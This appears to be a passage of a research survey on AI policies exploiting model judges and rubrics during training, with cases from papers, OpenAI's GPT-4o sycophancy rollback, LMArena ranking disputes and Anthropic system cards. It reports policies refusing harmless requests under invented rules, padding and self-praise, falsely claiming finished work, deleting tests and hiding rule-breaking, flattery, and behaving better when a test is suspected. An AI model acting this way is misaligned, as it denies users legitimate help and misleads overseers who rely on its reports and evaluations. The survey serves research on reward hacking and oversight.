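The judge and the people also failed for different reasons. Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems but was misled because it saw an answer first. The people in the reading task didn't have time to read the whole passage, so many of them could not have known the answer. Changing the procedure nearly eliminated the judge's false positives, while the people may have needed more time.

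### When people grade what a model judge has trained

A more direct comparison would train a policy against a model judge and then test whether people accept the same errors.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, came close to this at OpenAI. They trained a policy on school mathematics against a much smaller model judge, which they had trained to recognise correct solutions. The policy earned reward for convincing the judge with correct solutions in half of its attempts and with wrong solutions in the other half. They then retrained the judge on the new solutions and repeated the process.

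In the main human study, 75 people had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Over successive rounds, they became faster and more accurate at grading the solutions the policy wrote when its task was to be correct. Training the policy against a small model judge had made these solutions easier for people to check. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, without a judge, the solutions became long and hard to follow, and people graded them less accurately.

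The policy that wrote clearer solutions solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) follows up on this by separating the task of solving a problem from that of making the solution easy to check.

The deliberately wrong solutions became harder for people to spot as training went on, which suggests that errors made to fool a model judge can also fool people. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their verdicts. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

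The same pilot included a policy rewarded only for the judge's score, which is closer to ordinary training against a model judge. People's accuracy did not differ significantly across the rounds. But all the policies compared had learned to exploit a judge, so the result doesn't show whether people were fooled more than before training.

People were not fooled in a different kind of task, predicting the next line of an everyday conversation. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to do this, using a model judge that rewarded replies matching the meaning and content of what the person had really said. The judge's scores rose steadily during training. Two human annotators chose between the model's reply and the real one, without knowing which was which. They preferred the original model's reply 36.5% of the time and never preferred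 the trained model's reply.

The trained replies were wordy and overaccommodating, with needless affirmations, a display of warmth that exploited the model judge but put people off. But the judge and the annotators used different criteria. The judge scored similarity to the real reply, while the annotators chose the more natural one, and a reply can contain everything in the real one and still sound unnatural.

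None of these studies had people grade a policy's wrong answers from before and after it trained against an ordinary model judge, a test that would settle the question for correctness. Zhou's answers would suit this test because they are short, their mistakes are in simple arithmetic, and the answer key is certain. Giving some people 45 seconds and others unlimited time would also show whether the answers fool people in general or only those who don't have time to do the arithmetic.

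## Training against model judges of conduct and quality

Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, the helpfulness of an essay or the justification for a refusal can't be checked against an answer key. Researchers therefore usually check whether a policy has exploited a judge of conduct or quality by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of a stronger model. This works only if the responses that fool the judge don't also fool the stronger model.

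### A small judge that imitates a stronger one

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the strong judge. It scored replies from 0 to 9, mainly on how closely they followed the user's instruction, but also on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train small judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, because the researchers had also trained them to imitate the strong judge's written reasoning.

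Each small judge then supplied the reward for a policy, and the strong judge scored the policy's replies to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained against judges that did not reason eventually earned the maximum score from their own judge, while the strong judge's scores for the same policies collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy also failed to prevent it at all four strengths the researchers tried.

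Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters also came close to the maximum, but this time the strong judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. These policies had improved enormously by the standard the researchers had chosen in advance.

Checking the judges on existing replies would not have predicted the difference. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the strong judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 versus 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

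### Refusals that cite an invented rule

The researchers found that one of the most successful policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had stopped answering requests. It refused harmless ones, such as a request for a short essay on good habits, claiming that the platform's rules forbade them and making up a rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It also wrote a marker to suggest that the reply had ended, followed by an assessment that praised the refusal. The policy did this consistently across the 100 outputs that the researchers inspected.

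This is an extreme form of a performed value. Refusing the harmless request looks cautious, and citing a nonexistent rule makes the refusal look principled.

In the example Liu and colleagues analyse, the strong judge treats the invented rule as real in its reasoning. It concludes that refusing was correct, finds no adversarial content and gives the full 9 points. After seeing similar tricks in preliminary runs, the researchers had already instructed the judge to look for text crafted to win a high score and to mark such replies as very poor. They later rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still missed it.

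The policy succeeded with the strong judge despite never training against it. This may be because the small judge, which had learned from the strong judge's reasoning, picked up its blind spots along with its skill. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without that reasoning, policies learned tricks that worked on the small judge but not on the strong one. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge needs access to the strong judge's reasoning to be effective, but the result fits the blind-spot explanation equally well.

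### The same tricks on a public benchmark

The refusals also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a model judge compares each reply with one from a baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the refusing policy scored 89.6%, while the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores 50% by definition. OpenAI's o3, a far more capable model, scored 92.4%. The refusing policy scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. Policies that started from two other models scored lower on the benchmark, so the starting model matters too.

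Another policy, trained against a judge that picked the better of two replies, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. Its replies restated the user's request with extra requirements and then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and mark down the other reply for missing them.

For technical prompts, the benchmark's instructions have the judge write its own answer before comparing the two replies. Answering first protected Zhou's judge because a mechanical rule accepted only answers that matched the judge's own, but the benchmark's judge can still prefer a reply that contradicts its answer.

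Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the claim that people would reject these outputs is only an inference from their own inspection. The inference is safe for a user who wanted an essay and got none, since users dislike ethical refusals even more than model judges do. It is less safe for a paid rater, who may assume the platform really has such a rule.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

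To train a policy with a rubric, developers must turn the judge's verdicts on separate criteria into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts with this formula:

R = [Σ₊ w · g + Σ₋ |w| · (1 − g)] / Σ|w|

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the reply meets it and 0 if not. The first sum covers desirable features, which have positive weights. The second covers undesirable ones, which have negative weights, so a reply earns points when it lacks them. Dividing by the total weight gives a reward between 0 and 1.

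A made-up rubric for the paracetamol question shows how this works. The last two columns give the points that a correct judge would award.

| Criterion | Weight | Blunt reply | Sympathetic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the paracetamol taken today | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Warns that painkillers can be dangerous | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends contacting a health professional | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Acknowledges the pain | +1 | 0 | 1 |
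| Says that two more tablets are safe | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reward | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

The blunt reply wins narrowly. It could lose in two ways:

- **The judge makes a mistake.** If it treats the advice to read the label as adding up the dose, the sympathetic reply gets all 12 points.
- **The rubric rewards the wrong things.** Suppose it offers two more points for advice on storing medicines safely, and only the sympathetic reply includes some. A judge that makes no mistakes then gives that reply 10/14, or 0.71, and the blunt one 9/14, or 0.64.

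### Wrong credit from weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured both problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, supplied it in others. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verdicts but never supplied the reward.

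Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria, by weight, all three panel members rejected. This share is not the same as the judge's false positive rate.

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credit, medicine | Wrong share of new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

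Most of what the policy appeared to learn late in training with the weak judge was therefore false. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel, but the share of their new credit in medicine that was wrong rose by about the same amount.

An outside test suggests that the policy trained on the weak judge got worse later in training. The rising share alone doesn't show this, because it could also mean that the policy had run out of real improvements to make. The test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

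The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. About a third of the wrong credits went to replies that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Another fifth went to replies that were on topic but did not make the specific point. In other cases, the judge inferred a statement the reply never made. A vague, well-meaning reply can benefit from all these mistakes.

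The panel's accuracy limits what can be concluded from these figures. The researchers compared all the models with medical experts who had marked whether other answers met their criteria. On macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails, the weak judge scored 76.3 out of 100 and the strong one 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so they matched the experts about as well as the strong judge did. The strong judge's error rate may therefore look low partly because it shares some of the panel's mistakes. The results also suggest that a difference of four points between judges on existing answers can become a very large one during training.

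### When a correctly applied rubric favours the worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues next compared the medical policy trained on the strong judge with the model it started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubrics:

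| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are the likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a warning, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. A rubric can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. Under such a rubric, an extra sentence has some chance of earning points and little chance of losing any, so a policy gains by writing more. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, with more factual claims and also more false ones.

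The results for safety advice show the difference between displaying a value and acting on it. Some criteria required a safety statement, such as advice to see a doctor. The answers met 60.4% of these criteria, up from 25.6%, a larger rise than for any other kind of criterion. Yet the panel rated the answers slightly less safe than before, by 0.15 points. If the added statements had made the answers safer, the rating should have gone up.

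A strong judge can't correct this by applying the rubric more accurately, because the reply does contain the safety statements. In the paracetamol case, the judge would be right to award points for the warning and the referral, but the rubric lets a reply earn them without answering the question that matters.

The ratings without rubrics aren't neutral either. The panel had instructions to count false claims and mark down padding, which would favour shorter answers. No person compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. People might have preferred the longer ones, since length was also correlated with success among human readers on ChangeMyView. The evidence linking the rubrics' emphasis to the decline is also correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the policy with rebalanced rubrics.

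### Claiming to have met the criteria

A policy can also claim to have provided content that it left out. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) saw this in *OPD Before RL* when they trained models on science questions with rubrics. Before reinforcement learning, the models learned from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. In one version, the models copied complete answers that the teacher had been told to write for the highest possible score. In another, the models wrote their own answers and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word.

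The models that had copied complete answers learned to claim success. When asked to derive a result in statistical physics, one wrote that it had presented the derivation, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and that the answer met the criteria. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave this answer full marks. A model trained the other way wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and had the same judge regrade the flagged replies. They told it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. In a separate run, they removed the instruction telling the teacher to maximise its score. The model then learned a different trick: listing what an answer should discuss without discussing it. The researchers flagged and regraded those replies in a similar way.

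| What the model learned from first | Replies flagged | Average score before regrading | After regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answers by a teacher told to maximise its score | 75.2% (claims of success) | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Complete answers by a teacher without that instruction | 42.6% (outlines) | 0.677 | 0.362 |
| Teacher's probabilities on the model's own answers | 1.7% (claims of success) | 0.894 | 0.889 |

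About half of the apparent quality in the first two runs was therefore false. In the first run, the judge gave full marks to all eight replies for 41% of the prompts, so its scores for those prompts no longer separated answers from claims to have answered.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers already contained some claims of success, which the models copied and reinforcement learning then made more common. If so, whether a policy exploits a judge depends partly on what it learned to write before the judge scored any of its answers.

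#### What self-praise costs

Wang and colleagues, a separate team, measured the damage more cleanly by planting biases. A second judge gave a bonus to any reply with a chosen feature, while the researchers tracked the score without the bonus. Training on medical questions with no bonus raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With a bonus for phrases of blessing, it rose only to 43.2.

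In the medical runs, policies learned to use phrases of blessing after 68 steps and self-praise only after 460. This fits the team's finding that policies learn a display sooner when it already accompanies good replies. In the instruction-following runs, policies never learned to use phrases of blessing.

General benchmarks did not always reveal the harm. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, a bonus for self-praise lowered the trained model's score from 33.3 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed this model's decline. The two-point gap may be chance, and the self-praising medical model did score lower on Arena-Hard.

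### Whether better judges will fix this

Developers can reply that these failures come from weak judges and careless rubrics, both of which are improving. Several results support this reply. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the strong judge gave far less wrong credit than the weak one. By one panel member's ratings, switching to the strong judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

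The regrading by Wang and colleagues also shows that a judge may be able to detect a trick it has been rewarding. Under the new instructions, the same judge's average score for the replies full of claims fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A separate check of its quotations lowered the score only to 0.404.

Liu and colleagues had no such success when they warned their strong judge about invented rules. The demand for quotations may explain the difference, because a judge can't quote a derivation that doesn't exist. A judge asked only whether a refusal is justified can still quote the invented rule.

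Regrading is also an easier test than training, because the replies Wang and colleagues regraded came from a policy that had learned to satisfy the old instructions. A policy trained under the new instructions might learn to write quotable text that looks like a derivation. A critic slowed this kind of adaptation in mathematics but may help less with conduct and tone.

#### Watching for the moment when learning stops

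If developers can't prevent exploitation, they may still be able to stop training before it does much harm. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without it. This probability rises as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising until about the end. But the signal measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric leaves something out.

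In the planted-bias study, Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late replies in training logs. Across six runs, it located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, perhaps because a well-mannered reply looks normal until it is seen alongside others that are all well-mannered in the same way. Each run had only one planted bias, and a real judge may have many.

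### Repairing the rubric before training

Loopholes in a rubric are easier to close before a policy has learned to use them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) close them early by having one AI agent write a bad answer that earns full marks. If a second agent confirms that the answer has a serious defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The revision must lower the bad answer's score and pass a review. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

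In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks, so the revised rubric also checked for that error.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of replies where the better one was already known. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better reply 70.1% of the time on average, and repaired ones did so 77.1% of the time. The method reached only 72.8% when its bad answers were not written to exploit the rubric. In 13 of 15 comparisons, policies trained with the repaired rubrics did better than policies trained with rubrics from any rival method.

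The improvement was about 12 to 13 points on three test sets covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but under two points on the safety set. The safety score was already 89.9%, which left less room for improvement, but defects in reasoning may also be easier to confirm than defects in conduct. The same model was used as the attacker, the repairer and the reviewers, so the process can close only the loopholes that model identifies as defects.

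### Rubrics that penalise honest doubt

Honesty is a hard case for this kind of repair, because an honest answer sometimes has to refuse the question's terms. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks whose evidence can't support the conclusion the question demands. One asks for a single probability, without hedging, that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but its evidence includes no trials of prevention. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", even though a lack of evidence is not evidence of no effect. A confident answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no such figure scored 36.

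Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. An attacking model read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible on it. A rubric failed if the attacker's answer scored at least as well as an honest one while making claims the evidence didn't support. Between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics failed.

The researchers also selected 45 harder tasks, on which at least two of three earlier models' rubrics had failed. For these tasks, they told three models to make sure their rubrics rewarded faithful use of the evidence. Failure rates fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Only the last drop was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons.

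Better rubrics are possible in principle. When the researchers used rubrics based on a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed, none of the 45 failed. But that statement also defined which answers counted as dishonest, so the rubrics were tested against the same statement they were based on. To write such a statement, someone must first work out the honest answer, which is the laborious judgement that model-written rubrics were meant to replace.

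Even the failure rate depends on the grader. Qin and colleagues kept one set of rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that decided whether an answer went beyond the evidence. The share of rubrics that failed was 33% with Claude Opus 5 in that role, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both other models flagged every answer that Claude flagged, but the researchers could not establish which of the three was most accurate.

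## Evidence from deployed systems

A public failure in a deployed product can show that an exploited grader affected real users, but it seldom shows which change was responsible, because companies often change several things at once and outsiders rarely see the training data or the reward. The number of public failures is also a poor guide to how often failures happen, because unnoticed ones go unreported.

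### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave two accounts of what had gone wrong, the longer of which is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, covering whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding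 sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model had drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Such replies only display a good value, because they sound supportive but lack the honesty that makes support useful.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired replies and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new version, but the trial partly repeated the training signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should get more of them whether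 or not its advice has improved.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good test results and satisfied users and chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report, recounts users' complaints that the model had become too eager to please. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

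### Whether the feedback or its weight was at fault

OpenAI's explanation involves both a biased signal and a change in how much that signal counted. A made-up example shows how they can combine. Suppose the reward is

R = w · P + (1 − w) · U

where P is the primary signal, U is the signal from users and w is the weight of the primary signal. Flattery lowers P by 0.2 and raises U by 0.5.

| Weight of the primary signal | Effect of flattery on the reward |
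|---|---|
| 80% | −0.16 + 0.10 = −0.06 |
| 75% | −0.15 + 0.125 = −0.025 |
| 70% | −0.14 + 0.15 = +0.01 |

A developer who gives the primary signal 80% of the weight could test two changes separately, each lowering that weight by five points, and find that neither makes flattery increase the policy's reward. Making both changes would lower the weight to 70%, and flattery would then increase the reward. Users like flattery equally in all of these cases, so whether training reinforces it depends on the weighting.

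This doesn't rule out human feedback as a cause, since flattery would gain a model nothing if users did not reward it. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, but says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The role of a reward model is harder to assess. OpenAI presumably used a model to predict users' ratings during training, and that model may have exaggerated their preferences, but neither account describes this step. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. Retraining without the thumbs signal would help separate the possible causes, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

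The episode is therefore good evidence that human approval can reward flattery in a real product, as it did with the simulated users described earlier. It is weaker evidence about human judgement in general, because people with different tasks reacted to the model differently. Users in the trial liked it, expert testers had doubts, and other users complained within days. A user who clicks a thumbs-up judges one reply to their own question, while a tester who talks to the model for hours can see that it praises everything.

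OpenAI's remedies partly reflect this difference. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and block launches over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

### Public votes as a target

Chatbot Arena, the site whose users marked down refusals, also turns its votes into a public ranking. Its operator, LMArena, fits the votes to the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and assumes that

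P(model i beats model j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The strengths depend only on which model wins each vote, so a model that merely makes its answers more appealing can reach the same score as one that gives better answers.

In April 2025, Meta entered LMArena's rankings with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the entered version ranked second and the public version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the entered version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests, in which the model's replies were typically longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Willison (2025) records that LMArena also said it was changing its policies to prevent such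 confusion.

Length and emoticons seem to explain only part of the entered version's appeal to voters. When LMArena adjusted for features of style such as length and formatting, that version fell only from second to fifth. Its remaining advantage could have come from better content or from charm that the adjustment did not capture. The gap of 30 places also exaggerates the difference, because many models had nearly equal scores. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

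#### Choosing the variant that voters like

A developer can also fit a model to votes without training it, by entering several variants and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the months before Llama 4's release. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site.

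Choosing the highest of several scores favours luck as well as quality. Even if all the variants are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will on average be above the expected score of any one variant. To test this on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

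In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the identical copies' scores lay within the expected margin of error. The intervals for the two different variants also overlap. The researchers simulated much larger gains, of 50 to 100 points, but LMArena points out that these depend on how much they assumed the variants would differ. LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of the time, ignoring ties. LMArena adds that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

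New votes remove an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from choosing the variant with the most appealing style, because new voters will probably like that style too. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if early testing helps developers fit their models to what millions of people prefer. That is reasonable if the goal is to satisfy people's preferences. But if votes are a proxy for correct and honest answers, the same process selects for anything that wins votes, even if it doesn't make the answers more correct or honest.

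#### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the amount of training the same but varying the share of data that came from Arena contests. They then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
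| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score hardly changed, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting to the site. However, GPT-4o chose the winners, and LMArena rightly objects that the experiment contains no human votes. The result shows that training on data from a site where humans vote can raise a model judge's approval.

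Arena-Hard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the site's own, but the policies described earlier won on Arena-Hard by refusing requests, so such a correlation may not hold after training. A multiple-choice test of knowledge could also miss real improvements in conversation. And part of the gain may have come from familiar questions, since 7.3% of the prompts the researchers received from the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

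### Hidden reasoning about graders

No public episode involving a model judge resembles the GPT-4o update. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Their figures cover only Anthropic's models, so they can't show how common the behaviour is in other companies' models.

Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a grader, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, can miss cases where the model represents a grader internally without writing about it. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic looked for such cases with a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns a model's internal activations into short written descriptions. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each coding episode in training, generated a description for each token, and had a Claude model check the descriptions for signs of a grader. Because these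 descriptions can be wrong, they also compared them with a simpler measure of the activations, and the two broadly agreed.

Awareness of a grader was most common in coding environments where Anthropic had judged a model grader easy to exploit. It increased there during training but almost never appeared in the text. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary account of the card, puts the rate in these environments at about 24% of episodes. In about 6%, the model seemed to be considering how to exploit the grader. Anthropic measured a different version of the model from the one it released.

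An experiment then tested whether this awareness affected what the model wrote. The researchers weakened the internal activity associated with a grader and counted three habits in the model's messages to users:

- presenting minor decisions as judgement calls,
- "virtue signaling" about its own conduct,
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

All three became less common, and the graders of the model's behaviour gave high scores less often. The researchers did not measure other effects, but the code seemed to change little. This is the clearest sign from a commercial model's training that a policy can earn reward for displaying good conduct. The displays were mild, and Anthropic found no sign that they seriously harmed the model's alignment.

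This awareness was much less common in real coding sessions at Anthropic. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits and the reward also declined, but awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the training prompts must also encourage these habits.

In other cases, the display looks more deliberate. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a task that the model had to complete without macros. It used them anyway and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. Descriptions of its activations at that point included "compliance marker" and a trick to hide intent from code checks. In another case, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic calls such hidden reasoning rare and did not test whether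 it caused either action.

### Behaviour when a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test could show good values only while someone is grading it. Anthropic looked for such recognition in Mythos Preview using automated audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model through simulated situations, and excluded scenarios that openly mentioned testing. Signs of test awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly without any mention in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding sessions, the rate was about 0.3%, or seven of some 2,700 turns.

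In one scenario, a bank customer asked questions that hinted at suicide. The model gently offered crisis-line details, and its written reasoning treated the customer as a person in distress. The description of its activations, however, mentioned an assistant being graded on "warm, boundaried crisis support". The reply alone is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do if it didn't expect to be graded, though this doesn't show that its concern was insincere or that a real customer would get a worse reply.

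Mythos 5 sometimes wrote such thoughts down. In one test, a system was about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, with no pharmacist on duty. The model called this "a classic agentic safety test", considered the correct behaviour for the test, and decided to alert someone without intervening itself.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports more recent figures, based on a stricter definition, from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures count whole transcripts, so they are not comparable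 with the 7.6% figure, which counts turns. cheema criticizes the card for giving little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic describes the effects as modest for earlier models, in both its May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 and its June card for Sonnet 5. With Mythos 5, the researchers suppressed three internal patterns linked to test awareness. Suppressing one made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often still noted the ethical problem in its reasoning but went ahead. The researchers suggest that awareness of a test may matter more for acting on a concern than for noticing it. This interpretation is tentative, because suppressing unrelated patterns sometimes affected misbehaviour by a similar amount.

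An outside test found a larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on one task with one added line, and calls it very tentative. The line may also have worked as a hint to behave well. Still, a developer who ran only the labelled version would think Fable 5.2 far more honest than it was without the label.

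### Who notices a failure

OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days because a vast number of people were using it and some disliked the flattery enough to complain. The flattery was also extreme, and a milder version might have kept users happy for months. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

If a policy scores well only with a model judge, the chance that someone discovers the problem depends on what users see. Users would quickly notice a chatbot that cited invented rules to refuse harmless requests, but they would have little reason to report a coding assistant for saying it had followed instructions, even if training had rewarded saying so instead of more careful work. Anthropic found that habit by examining the model's internals, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

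Good conduct that appears only under test is harder still for users to recognise. They may see the bad behaviour, but they don't know that the model behaved well when a judge was scoring it. To find this out, someone has to compare test transcripts with records of real use, and usually only the developer has both. Another model judge may not help if the same displays fool it.

Human reviewers can miss cheating too. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks, the benchmark's grader marked some attempts as cheating. peralice skimmed them, read the model's explanations and concluded that the grader had made a mistake. But the grader was right. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code were not the ones it said it had used.
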